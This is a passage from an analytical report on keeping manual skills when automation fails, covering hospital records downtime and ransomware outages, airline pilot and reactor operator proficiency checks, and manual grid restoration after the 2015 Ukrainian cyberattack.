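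When the records system comes back, staff have to enter what they recorded on paper. In 2020 the Cleveland Clinic cut one of its hospitals off from the network to stop a ransomware attack from spreading. Radiologists there wrote their reports on paper, read images on the scanners' own screens and saved them on discs. Afterwards, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, staff had to send the images to the archive manually and dictate the reports again. A drill with imaginary patients can easily leave this stage out, because nobody will need their records afterwards.

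### What the rules ask for

ONC recommends that hospitals hold an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year. It also recommends training clinicians to order and chart on paper, giving them a small reference card, and rehearsing a ransomware attack from both the clinical and the technical side. Its reason is that many organisations probably employ people who don't know how to work with paper records.

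ONC marks training and testing staff on downtime procedures as "required", meaning that it is mandatory under a federal rule or a condition of government funding. It lists the annual unannounced drill only as a potentially useful way to do this, and says that the guide is not a legal standard. ONC also recommends testing equipment more often than people: weekly for the read-only copy, monthly for the generator and quarterly for the standby computer site, but yearly for the staff drill.

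Larsen and colleagues found that federal rules require a hospital to have a contingency plan but offer no framework for building one or checking that it works. The hospital they studied had disaster plans on file and met the requirements of HIPAA, the US law on health information, and the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories. Its laboratory had taken part in some drills without the computers, but its emergency department had never held a comprehensive one. In 2016, a ransomware attack shut down every system for about 48 hours, and restoring them one by one took roughly another 48.

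### How ready hospitals were

The best-known survey of preparedness, *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity* (Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh, 2014), is now more than a decade old. Of the 59 large US health systems contacted, 50 replied. In the previous three years, 96% of the 50 had had at least one unplanned downtime, and 70% had had one lasting more than eight hours. Three reported that a downtime had injured one or more patients. Most had adopted only some of the practices that the researchers thought useful, and hardly any practice was in use at all 50.

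These were large organisations that belonged to a group for sharing good practice in health technology, so smaller hospitals may well have been worse prepared. Sittig said in Relias Media's *EHR failures can be dangerous without having a contingency plan* that most organisations would be "hard pressed to imagine" how to carry on for eight hours without computers. He and Singh are also among the main writers of the SAFER guides. The current guide recommends stocking each ward with enough forms for at least eight hours, but 70% of their own respondents had already had a longer outage.

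Later figures looked better, but all were self-reported. HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, found in 2016 that most hospitals said they kept paper forms and trained and tested their staff on their contingency plans, though "training and testing" could mean an overnight exercise or a slide show with a quiz. More than half had experienced an unplanned disruption, and about a quarter of those said it had delayed care. According to Health Data Management's *OIG*, a trade report on the same survey, 95% of hospitals had a written plan, but only about two-thirds had one that met the four HIPAA requirements examined.

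For a paper published in 2018, Larsen and two colleagues from the laboratory study searched 80,381 safety reports, which staff file when something goes wrong or nearly does, and found 76 that explicitly involved a records downtime. Almost half of the 76 (37 reports) concerned laboratory orders and results, and 11 concerned medication. In 35 cases, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or there was none to follow. In another 21, they had carried one out successfully, so a patient can be put at risk even when a procedure works as written. The small total is weak evidence of how common these problems are, because staff in the middle of an outage may not stop to file a report, and they have nothing to report when a procedure works perfectly. But within the 76 cases, problems were concentrated at the points where one department has to tell another something about a particular patient.

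Larsen and colleagues compared the laboratory's paper records from the outage in the 2016 attack with its electronic records from the same period a year earlier, for 15 kinds of test that the emergency department often ordered. Eleven of the 15 were slower during the outage. On average a test took 20 minutes longer, an increase of 62%. The largest delay was for magnesium levels, which took 36 minutes longer, an increase of 173%. The comparison used 293 tests from the outage and more than 10,000 from the year before, and for some kinds of test there were fewer than ten.

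Even so, the 62% figure probably understates the delay. The measurement covered only the time between the laboratory accepting a sample and the analyser finishing. Under the downtime procedure, staff were supposed to record when they reported each result, but they rarely did, so nobody could measure how long results took to reach a doctor. Staff told the researchers that the real delays ran to several hours. At a second hospital in the same network, the paper records were too incomplete to analyse.

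The interviews with 17 employees at the two hospitals help explain why a laboratory that had held drills was still overwhelmed. On a normal day, its machines can process about 6,000 tests an hour, and only 15% of tests need human intervention. During the outage, every test did. Doctors and nurses didn't realise this and kept ordering the full range of tests. A laboratory can rehearse its own procedure repeatedly without discovering this problem, because the extra work comes from people in other departments who aren't in the drill.

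Some staff remembered only half of the procedure and made up a "close enough" version of the rest, and the next shift had to make sense of their work. Old copies of the procedure were still lying around next to the current one. A senior nurse who would normally have checked the whole ward on a screen had to trust that everyone else was doing their job.

### Drills on a virtual ward

*Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to hold a drill without disturbing patients. In July 2024, 60 staff at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea sat at computers in one room and treated seven imaginary outpatients in a virtual copy of the building. The patients arrived, saw a doctor, had tests, paid and collected their prescriptions during a simulated outage of the main records and ordering systems.

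All seven patients completed the exercise, in 25 to 47 minutes each, and every prescription and bill was correct by its measures. A panel of five facilitators judged that the set-up met 80% of the readiness checks. The exercise exposed some technical faults, including gaps in users' permissions, and took less staff time than the previous year's conventional exercise.

The exercise was an easy test of manual capability, though. Staff had two training sessions beforehand, and there were about nine of them for each patient, at a hospital that sees about 3,500 outpatients a day. Judging by the staff hours used, the exercise lasted about 80 minutes. The scenario also assumed that the hospital's network still worked, so staff could use an emergency prescription program that ran over it. This tested one computer system as a substitute for another, and a ransomware attack could easily disable both.

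Bae and colleagues also describe a German exercise in which twenty intensive care nurses each looked after three patients, played by actors, while a simulated cyberattack altered the readings on the monitors. Only about 60% of the nurses noticed that anything was wrong with the equipment. An outage drill would not have revealed this problem, but the exercise was close to a reliance drill, in which the machine stays on and gives wrong information.

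### Ransomware and the long outage

In the early hours of 14 May 2021, Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which ran all the country's public health services, including 54 acute hospitals, switched off all its computer systems to contain a ransomware attack. The attackers had been inside its network for eight weeks, after an employee opened an infected spreadsheet. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the independent review that the HSE's board commissioned, clinicians immediately lost patient records and laboratory systems, and many went back to pen and paper. They also lost email and networked phones, so they used mobiles, old analogue phone lines and faxes, and met face to face. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, from surgery to radiotherapy.

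A week later the attackers released the key that unlocked the data. A month after the attack, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, it had restored 1,075 of 1,087. PwC thought that recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key, with significant loss of data, because the HSE only periodically copied its backups to offline tape. *A resilient workforce* (2023) reports that the HSE restored radiology, diagnostics, maternity and cancer services first, so not every ward would have been on paper for all 130 days. After the systems came back, staff at Cork University Hospital still had backlogs of reporting and data storage, which they did not clear until day 210.

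PwC found that the response teams could not at first concentrate on the most urgent systems, because nobody had listed which ones those were. A tabletop exercise would have exposed this gap, and a few department heads could have used it to write the list in an afternoon.

Other problems came up only because the outage lasted. One week in, doctors, nurses and midwives received a clinical indemnity, which protects them if a patient brings a claim over their care. Staff in a four-hour drill don't need to ask who is legally responsible for a mistake made without the patient's history. PwC also praised staff for going "above and beyond", but as with the managers at Google after Hurricane Sandy, it would be unwise to plan on the same effort in the third month.

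The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the United States, could disrupt a hospital even if its own records system kept working. Bae and colleagues report that claims processing stopped at thousands of organisations, which had to use paper for weeks to months. A hospital that practises only for the loss of its own system could pass every drill and still be unprepared for the loss of a supplier's.

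### Staff who had never used a paper chart

Bainbridge worried that plants were "riding on" the skills of an earlier generation, and the same concern applies to hospitals. According to Larsen and colleagues, 72% of US hospitals had electronic records in 2011 and 96% by 2015. A nurse who qualified after that may never have used a paper chart outside a drill, and the colleagues who remember paper are retiring.

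There is some evidence that staff used to electronic records struggle to work on paper. In the 2016 attack, nurses told Larsen and colleagues that they had received no formal downtime training and had to rely on older nurses who had worked before electronic health records. The older nurses became overloaded because they also had their own patients. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a later survey by Zhao and colleagues of surgical trainees at a trauma centre hit by ransomware. Trainees who were competent with digital systems had difficulty adapting to manual ones, and senior surgeons had to do extra work to teach them. The adverse effects on the trainees lasted two months. In *Empowering the nursing workforce for cyber-resilience*, Dorosti, Soheili and colleagues (2026) wrote that nurses frequently lack formal training for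 the loss of these systems.

Staff and researchers have documented the problem only through what people report about themselves and their colleagues. None of these studies compares the errors of staff who trained to work on paper with those of staff who didn't.

A German study, however, found few problems with prescribing on paper. In July 2025 a cyberattack forced the AMEOS St. Josef psychiatric hospital in Oberhausen to suspend electronic prescribing. Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack*, reviewed the prescription records of 250 inpatients for two weekends, when staff had to prescribe on paper, and for the month that followed. They found two minor copying errors and no harm to patients. They write that staff adapted quickly and treatment continued without delay.

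This study deserves some weight as a counter-example because it counts errors. But a records review finds only errors that left a trace in the records, and at least one of the researchers works at the hospital. Psychiatric inpatients also probably need fewer urgent tests and drug changes than emergency patients, which makes working on paper easier. The result suggests that prescribing on paper is not very hard to pick up again, but it is weak evidence about whether an emergency department could match hundreds of blood results to the right people.

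A hospital could check fairly cheaply whether its recent recruits work as well on paper as its long-serving nurses. It could give both groups the same simulated patients and downtime forms, then count the errors and time the work. If the recruits did worse, the hospital would know whom to train and could repeat the test the following year to see whether the training had worked.

### Short drills and long outages

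| Event | What staff lost | What still worked | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean exercise, 2024 (Bae and colleagues) | Records and ordering, in the scenario | Network, messaging, emergency prescription program | About 80 minutes |
| London intensive care unit (Lalmahomed and colleagues) | Clinical system and parts of the network | Offline or printed charts | 8 hours |
| US hospital, 2016 (Larsen and colleagues) | Every computer system | Laboratory analysers, unconnected | About 4 days, the last 2 partial |
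| Ireland, 2021 (PwC) | All national systems, email, networked phones | Mobile and analogue phones, fax | Over 4 months to restore nearly everything |

Longer outages also tend to leave staff with less information. Larsen and colleagues note that hospital plans often leave out a total shutdown, because planners assume that at least the read-only copy will survive. In a ransomware attack, the copy may be lost, or the hospital may have to switch it off as a precaution. A short drill with the read-only copy still running therefore gives staff the patient's history, drug list and recent results, which are most of what they would lack in a serious attack. A copy that survives also goes out of date. It is still a good guide to the patient after a few hours, but after two weeks it is missing everyone admitted since the outage began.

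Hospitals have good reason to keep drills short, because longer ones would endanger patients. If working on paper slows urgent blood tests by 62% or more, a week-long drill would impose that delay on sick people who had not agreed to it. According to *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, a real breakdown substantially increased the workload, though its effect on crowding varied. The paper describes a controlled experiment on such a breakdown as neither practically feasible nor ethically acceptable, a judgement about research that also applies to a long live drill. And if 85% of laboratory tests normally run without anybody touching them, no hospital could staff its laboratory for such a drill.

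Short drills also match the length of the usual outage. Bae and colleagues cite a Dutch analysis covering 20 years, which found 39 computer failures that disrupted emergency care. Hospitals resolved 36 of them within hours. Practising for these failures is still worthwhile, because all 39 closed an emergency department and 69% also stopped operations.

The defence is right about live drills with real patients, but counting outages gives too little weight to the long ones. If each of those 36 had lasted eight hours, they would total 12 days without computers, less than a single month-long attack. In a long outage, working on paper also depends on things a short drill barely tests, such as the supply of forms, the stamina of the older nurses and the handling of a growing pile of paper that somebody must eventually type in.

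A hospital could practise the tenth day of an attack without running a ten-day drill. In a simulation room, with actors or imaginary patients, staff could take over a ward as it would be by then, with no read-only copy of the records, nine days of handwritten notes by people who have gone home, some results missing, and a few patients with two temporary numbers. An hour of this would test whether one shift can work from another's paper records, which the 2016 interviews suggest is a weak point. In a separate session, staff could enter a day's worth of practice forms into a test copy of the system and count the mistakes.

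Planned downtimes offer another chance to check whether staff can work on paper. Records systems sometimes have to go down for upgrades, so patients already bear that risk, and a hospital could learn more from the downtime by setting a standard beforehand and measuring performance against it. It would need to assign someone solely to record when each sample arrived and when a doctor got the answer. In 2016 the staff were too busy to record these times, so nobody knows how late the results were.

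## Licence checks for airline pilots and reactor operators

In the United States, airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators keep the right to do their jobs only if they have done them recently and often enough and pass regular tests. These are some of the strictest routine checks of manual ability in civilian work. A nurse, by contrast, can keep her licence without ever using a paper chart. Experiments with pilots have shown that someone can satisfy the rules and still struggle when the automation fails.

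### Practice minimums and simulator sessions

An airline pilot may fly passengers in a type of aircraft only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan cite this rule as an example of a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent work. It ensures that a pilot has recently handled the aircraft close to the ground, but it doesn't require any hours of flying by hand or any navigation without the computer. A long-haul pilot could meet it and leave the autopilot on for most of every flight.

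In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported an experiment in which they trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and move the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) see the influence of this research in the rules for US pilots generally. These rules let a pilot fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but the limit is six months for flying on instruments, which takes more thought.

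Airline pilots also return regularly to a simulator, where instructors can fail an engine without putting anyone at risk. According to AOPA, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, these sessions have traditionally included an engine failure just as it becomes too late to abandon the take-off, landing approaches on one engine, and recovery from wind shear (a sudden change in the wind). Pilots therefore have a good idea of what will go wrong. Many of them train within a three-month window around a set month, so they also know roughly when the session will be.

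Examiners have sensible reasons to use a familiar script. If two pilots face different failures, one may do worse only because his was harder. Examiners can mark a standard manoeuvre against fixed limits, and an airline can compare this year's results with last year's. The traditional failures also call for a fast, correct reaction, so pilots should rehearse them until they hardly have to think. But an engine failure is easier to handle when the pilot expects it.

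### The same emergency with and without a warning

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested airline pilots on abnormal events in the form they knew from training, and then on events that came unexpectedly. The pilots took longer to respond to the unexpected events and had substantial trouble applying procedures they had learned.

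That summary of the results comes from Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They also point out a weakness in the experiment, which is that the 2013 paper did not report any check that the pilots were surprised. They designed their own experiment to fill this gap, giving the same pilots the same emergency with and without warning.

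Researchers briefed 20 airline pilots on recovering from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. In the standard recovery, pilots start by disconnecting the autopilot and automatic throttle, then push the nose down. They level the wings after that, although their instinct may be to do it first. Each pilot practised recovering from eight upsets in a simulator, four of them stalls, and repeated the last one until he got it right.

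Each pilot then met the same stall twice. In one run, the experimenters told him that a stall would happen when he reached a landmark. In the other, they told him falsely that the stall exercises were over and that the next part was about illusions of movement. Just before the landmark, they asked him to rate how sick he felt on a scale printed low beside the throttle, so that he was looking away from his instruments when the stall began. Half of the pilots did the runs in the opposite order, so practice could not explain the difference.

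Landman and colleagues scored 20 pilots on four steps of the stall recovery. When surprised, six pilots met as many steps as when warned, six met one fewer, three met two fewer and five met three fewer. Their measured sweating rose more in the surprise run, and they confirmed afterwards that they had not expected the stall. One said he felt "completely unprepared".

All 20 recovered safely in both runs, without a large loss of height. The researchers also admit that their practice session was too short to make the pilots fully proficient, and some had missed steps even with a warning. Better training might have made the procedure resistant to surprise. Making the pilots look away may also have delayed them by a second or two for reasons unrelated to their state of mind, though several thought the distraction was realistic.

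In a real emergency the crew must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and then do the right thing. A check that follows a familiar script tests only the last step, because the crew already know what fault to expect. A pilot who fails a check on an announced engine failure is plainly not ready. A pilot who passes has shown that he can handle an engine failure once he knows he has one, but this gives little evidence about whether he would recognise an unfamiliar fault while tired and thinking about something else.

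### Hand control and the thinking behind it

In the 2014 experiment, Casner and colleagues assessed hand flying separately from the thinking it requires. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator for about five hours. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying without automation early in their careers. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, but only two ever switched off the flight director as well. The flight director is a display that shows which way to move the controls, so a pilot who follows it flies by hand but leaves the decisions to a computer.

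The pilots flew a route stored in the aircraft's navigation computer, using different levels of automation. They had kept their hand-flying skills fairly well, though Casner and colleagues described them as a little rusty. On the descent towards the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot on, 23% with it off, and 15% with both the autopilot and the flight director off. These differences were not statistically significant.

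Pilots flew worst by hand with partial automation. During the missed approach, the climb away from an abandoned landing, pilots broke the speed limit in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 2 of 32 with neither autopilot nor flight director. The pattern was similar on the descent, where the researchers suspected that, with the autopilot off, the automatic throttle caused trouble or pilots didn't understand it well. A drill that removes only part of a system can leave people with a combination they have never learned to use, which may be harder than doing without the system altogether.

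The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer, using radio beacons as earlier crews did. None of them ever practised this. They lost track of the flight, although all but one remembered how to tune a beacon. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three went below the minimum permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away. Only one of the 16 pilots got through the arrival, the approach and the missed approach without any of these errors.

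The experimenters also gave each pilot three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them. The pilots nearly always noticed something odd but often failed to check the other instruments. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned height, although other altimeters were correct. When all the speed readings were wrong, all but one flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the controls to warn of a stall. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times before they sorted out the problem, and one set it off 13 times.

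During normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off the stall warning more often when the speed readings failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their thinking skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing. A correlation among 16 people can't establish this, because pilots who daydream in a simulator may simply be less careful at everything.

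Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They did no better with the three faults than the other nine. The comparison is too small to show that such training is useless, but it fits the suspicion that airlines practise a few well-known faults and that pilots learn little beyond them.

The 16 pilots in the experiment were paid volunteers, and there was no comparison group of equally experienced pilots who had flown without automation, so some of the errors may have had causes other than lost practice. The copilot worked for the experimenters and had been told not to point out mistakes, whereas a real colleague would probably have caught several of them. Airline pilots also may not need to navigate by radio beacon at all if the navigation computer almost never fails. But reading the chart and knowing what comes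 next are useful even with the computer running, since the crew is supposed to check that it is following the right course.

Accident figures suggest the same priorities. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cites a British analysis of accidents in 2010 and 2011. Crew mistakes were the main cause of more than half. Failures of non-technical skills, such as judgement and communication, accounted for 32%, and errors in managing the aircraft for 14%.

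### How much recent practice matters

Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a less reassuring test of hand control, in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their performance on all five was below the standard for the US airline transport pilot certificate, the licence airline captains hold. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled.

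This contradicts the 747 experiment less than it seems to. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being 300 feet off the assigned height. A licensing standard may well be tighter, so the same flying could be safe but not good enough to earn the licence again. An organisation that says its staff "can still do it by hand" should say whether it means safely or to the licensing standard.

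*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) has the best sample, with 126 pilots who were randomly selected rather than volunteers. Each flew a precision approach, the final guided descent to a runway, by hand and without a flight director. According to Gan and Gan, the main result was that recent flying practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. A 2010 simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues also found a link between recent flying and manual handling.

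Among these pilots, recent practice was a better guide to manual flying skill than a long career. That is bad news for organisations that rely on long-serving staff, as the hospitals described earlier did when younger nurses turned to colleagues who had worked on paper years before. The evidence is observational, so pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways. A precision approach also depends heavily on fine control, and experience could still count for more in deciding what to do about an unusual fault.

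Long-haul crews get the least practice at flying by hand because they make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily on each one. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend training aimed at manual skills, or arranging the work so that pilots practise on the job, for example by moving them between long-haul and short-haul flying more often. Pilots would then get some of their practice on regular flights instead of in a simulator.

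### Encouraging practice without counting it

In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both normal flights and training. It cited an increase in handling errors and argued that constant use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skill. Later that year, a joint government-industry working group made a similar recommendation.

Kathy Abbott of the FAA gave figures from a review of safety data, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. Manual handling errors featured in 30% of the major incidents, but in less than 10% of the cases from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which crews send their own accounts. One explanation is that handling errors tend to have serious consequences. Another is that pilots don't report handling errors they quickly correct. If the second is right, staff reports would be a poor way to detect declining skill, for the same reason that hospital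 safety reports understate trouble during a computer outage.

Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General examined what the FAA had done and, according to Gan and Gan, concluded that the agency had no way to ensure that pilots who had learned to manage the automation could still fly well by hand. The FAA had asked for more hand flying, but it wasn't measuring how often pilots did it and was poorly placed to find out.

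Hours flown with the autopilot off would not be hard to count in principle, since an aircraft's recorders can presumably show when it was on. But the 747 experiment suggests that this count would mislead. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off, and Casner and colleagues thought that merely following the flight director was probably not enough to keep a pilot's reading of the instruments sharp. The count would therefore include a lot of practice that does little for the skill most at risk. A useful count would also record whether the flight director was off, though no recorder can show whether the pilot was keeping track of the route in his head.

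Leonidov (2025) reports in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* that pilots with varied experience, including a lot of hand-flying in light aircraft, often have stronger basic skills when they move to automated cockpits. This suggests that some of the difference between pilots exists before an airline hires them. Casner and colleagues warned that hand skills last only if a pilot learned them thoroughly in the first place, so the fairly reassuring 2014 result may not apply if airlines hire people with less of this early practice. In September 2026, Gan and Gan still gave the federal minimum as three take-offs and landings in 90 days, which doesn't measure how well a pilot flies.

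### Taking away the script

The usual answer to predictable checks is to vary the training. Pilots who don't know which failure is coming, or when, have to work out what has gone wrong before they can deal with it, which a familiar script doesn't make them practise. If the details also change each time, they are more likely to learn the principle behind a failure than one set of movements. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, recommends varying the type of scenario and the timing of events. Landman and colleagues supported this, citing their own results and sports research in which varied practice carried over better to new situations.

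Small simulator trials with airline pilots have since suggested the same thing. Pilots who practised failures in mixed order, without knowing which was next, coped better with a new combination of failures than pilots who repeated each failure until they knew it. The mixed-order group had been slower to name the fault during practice, so a manager who watched only the practice sessions might have preferred the training that prepared pilots less well. The pilots took the final test soon after training, so the trials did not show whether the advantage would last until the next year's session.

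Varied training has to fit into crowded schedules. An airline pilot writing for AOPA describes how hard it already is to get about a twelfth of an airline's pilots into a simulator each month, alongside holidays and the flying programme. For EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and the airline KLM developed a simple technique for crews to use when they are startled or surprised. They designed the training to fit the time slot and equipment of an ordinary recurrent session, and put forty KLM pilots through it. An airline would find it easier to adopt training like this than to add another day in the simulator.

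Hancock and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that nobody can train for the unknown. Once pilots have rehearsed a response to something, it is no longer a surprise. Aircraft systems can now get into too many different states for each to have a checklist. Manufacturers and regulators have also removed many of the known causes of accidents, so the ones that remain are increasingly odd. In 1989 the crew of United Airlines Flight 232 lost all hydraulic pressure over Iowa and steered with engine thrust alone, helped by an airline captain who was on board as a passenger. Many people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, but many survived. A routine check of a normal crew would not have tested an emergency like this.

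The objection doesn't show that varied training is pointless. The 747 pilots who followed a faulty altimeter needed the habit of comparing it with the one on the other side of the cockpit, not previous experience of that fault, and pilots can practise the habit on many different faults. But the objection does limit what we can conclude from a good result. Hancock and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Cruit and others in which some pilots with fewer flying hours used their past experience to manage an unexpected event, while some with more hours didn't. Flying hours are easy to count, so it is tempting to rely on them instead of testing whether pilots can handle the unexpected.

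Surprise is also difficult to produce on purpose. Hancock and colleagues note that it is hard to truly startle people, even in a simulator. A pilot in a recurrent session knows that something will fail. Landman and colleagues had to mislead their pilots by inventing a second experiment, but an airline could probably deceive its pilots about the purpose of a session only once. Without lying, an examiner can keep the type and timing of the failure secret, include some sessions in which the expected failure doesn't come, and begin with a fault that gives no alarm.

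It is hard to confirm from accidents that any of this works, because crashes are so rare that even a very good training programme can hardly reduce their number noticeably. The evidence has to come from how pilots perform in simulators, so the content of those sessions matters a great deal.

### Reactor operators

The rules for US reactor operators require more time on the job. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed operator keeps active status only by working at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the post each calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a week and a half of full-time work. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before resuming it. Each licence holder must also pass an operating test every year. Requalification, the continuing programme required to keep a licence, includes yearly practice of specified abnormal events,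 using a simulator where necessary.

Practice minimums and tests catch different people. The shift minimum catches a licensed operator who has moved to a desk job and rarely enters the control room, even if he remembers enough to pass an exam. The test can catch someone who has sat through every shift but is still not up to the work. An organisation with only the minimum would be trusting that time in the control room produces skill, while one with only the test could have people who prepare for a week each year and forget most of it afterwards.

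The 40-hour rule also gives the plant a way to deal with a lapse without taking away the operator's licence for good or sending him straight back to the controls. Its weakness is that it requires a set amount of time rather than a level of performance. The requirement is the same whether somebody missed the minimum by one shift or worked no shifts at all, although the second person has presumably forgotten more.

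Bainbridge's argument about process plants also applies to the shift minimum. When a reactor is running steadily, operators spend much of a shift watching. Seven such shifts keep them familiar with the plant, its displays and their colleagues, which will help them follow events when something goes wrong, but may give them very little practice in the actions they would need to take in an emergency. They get that practice mostly from the rehearsed abnormal events, which is a good reason to make those rehearsals compulsory.

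| | US airline pilots | US reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent practice | 3 take-offs and landings in the type in 90 days | 7 eight-hour or 5 twelve-hour shifts a quarter |
| What it ensures | Recent handling near the ground | Recent time doing the job |
| What it can miss | Hand-flying at other times, navigation without the computer | Taking action in an emergency, if the shifts were quiet |
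| If someone falls short | May not serve in that type until current again | 40 supervised hours before resuming |
| Test | Recurrent simulator sessions | Operating test every year |
| Abnormal events | Traditionally a familiar set, such as engine failure on take-off | A specified set, practised yearly |

The pilots' rule covers the few minutes of a flight that most need manual skill, while the operators' rule requires whole shifts, whatever happens in them. A combination would probably be better for both jobs. Pilots might need a minimum amount of raw-data flying, with the flight director off, and operators a minimum number of hands-on changes to the plant or its simulator. Adding such a requirement to the existing rules would be cheaper than setting up a new scheme, because someone already keeps the records.

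The checks for both jobs use a specified list of abnormal events, which ensures that everybody practises the important ones but also tells them what to revise. The pilot experiments aren't direct evidence about reactor operators, but they give reason to suspect that operators, too, would do worse with an event that was off the list. Control-room crews usually have more people and more time than two pilots in a stall, and they work through written procedures together, which may help them with an unfamiliar fault.

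### What a high pass rate means

Suppose an airline checks 200 pilots on an engine failure during take-off and 196 pass. The 98% pass rate measures how well they handle a fault they have rehearsed. The number who could cope with an unrehearsed fault might be just as high or as low as 80. Repeating the same check the next year wouldn't show which.

All 16 pilots in the 747 experiment were flying for US carriers, so they had presumably passed their employers' checks. Yet 15 of them made at least one significant error when they had to navigate without the computer. The checks covered other skills, so licensing these pilots wasn't a mistake.

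The simplest way to make a pass rate more informative is to give each person one rehearsed and one unrehearsed event in the same session and record both results. If the two scores are close, the skill is probably general. If people do well on the rehearsed event and badly on the unrehearsed one, they have learned the test. Landman and colleagues' experiment is a model for this because it compared each pilot with himself.

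The timing of the test also matters. Landman and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Ledegang and Groen in which pilots had substantial difficulty recovering from a stall without a refresher. A check that follows a refresher measures how well people do an hour after being reminded, but an emergency will come at some point in the months between sessions. Testing before training would take no extra simulator time, and it would show how much a pilot had retained since the last session and which parts of the job to practise for the rest of the day.

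Examiners should record more than pass or fail. All 20 pilots in Landman and colleagues' study recovered from the stall both with and without a warning, so pass marks would have shown no difference. By counting the steps, the researchers found that 14 of the 20 did worse without a warning. An airline that kept such scores could see its pilots getting slower or skipping steps while they were all still passing.

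If someone fails an exercise, retrains on it and then passes it, the pass shows that they have learned that exercise, but not necessarily that they can handle others like it. A different fault of the same kind would be a better retest. Repeating a known test also makes it easier to share answers, as officers in the US Air Force's nuclear missile force were caught doing in 2014.

Examiners can still test the familiar emergencies. Pilots do lose engines on take-off, and it would be reckless to license someone who couldn't deal with it. A regulator could keep that check as a minimum that nearly everyone should pass, and publish the results separately from those on unfamiliar events. A sensible test of unfamiliar events would be hard enough that a good number of people fail. If almost everybody passed it anyway, year after year and with new faults each time, the airline would have good grounds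 for saying its pilots can fly without the automation.

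## Restoring a power grid without its control computers

Power grid operators control their equipment through computers and may be hundreds of kilometres away from it, whereas reactor operators work in the same building as their reactor. Each substation, a site where power lines meet and transformers change the voltage, has a device that sends readings to a control centre and carries out commands from it. To disconnect a line, an operator selects a circuit breaker (a very large switch) on a screen, and the breaker opens. Other programs use the readings to estimate how power is flowing and what would happen if a line failed.

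If a grid's control computers stop, crews have to drive to the substations and do the switching manually. Each crew reads the voltages from the panels, reports them by phone or radio, and opens or closes breakers when the control centre tells them to. The operators in the centre no longer have a live picture of the grid, so they have to work out its state from the crews' reports.

A black start means restarting a dead grid from generators that need no outside power. Most power stations can't start this way because they need electricity from the grid to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A few stations, many of them hydroelectric, can start alone and send power to the bigger ones. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, since generation has to match demand at all times. During Portugal's black start in 2025, the blocks were about 5 megawatts at first,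 then 10 and 30, according to INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. Reconnecting faster could have caused swings in frequency and voltage. Each group of running stations and customers forms an island, and operators join the islands together once they are stable.

Operators may have to switch a grid by hand without needing a black start, as in Ukraine in 2015, or carry out a black start while most of the control computers still work, as in Spain and Portugal in 2025. US regulators have studied what would happen if a grid needed manual switching and a black start at once.

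### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers got into the control systems of Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to nearly 225,000 consumers, a figure given in *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-linked research centre on cyber defence. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, they disconnected seven substations at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, which trains cybersecurity staff, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats.

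According to SEL, which makes equipment for power grids, the attackers also tried to slow the repair by flooding the companies' phone systems with automated calls, corrupting the devices that linked substations to the control centres, and remotely switching off the backup power for a server room and a telephone system.

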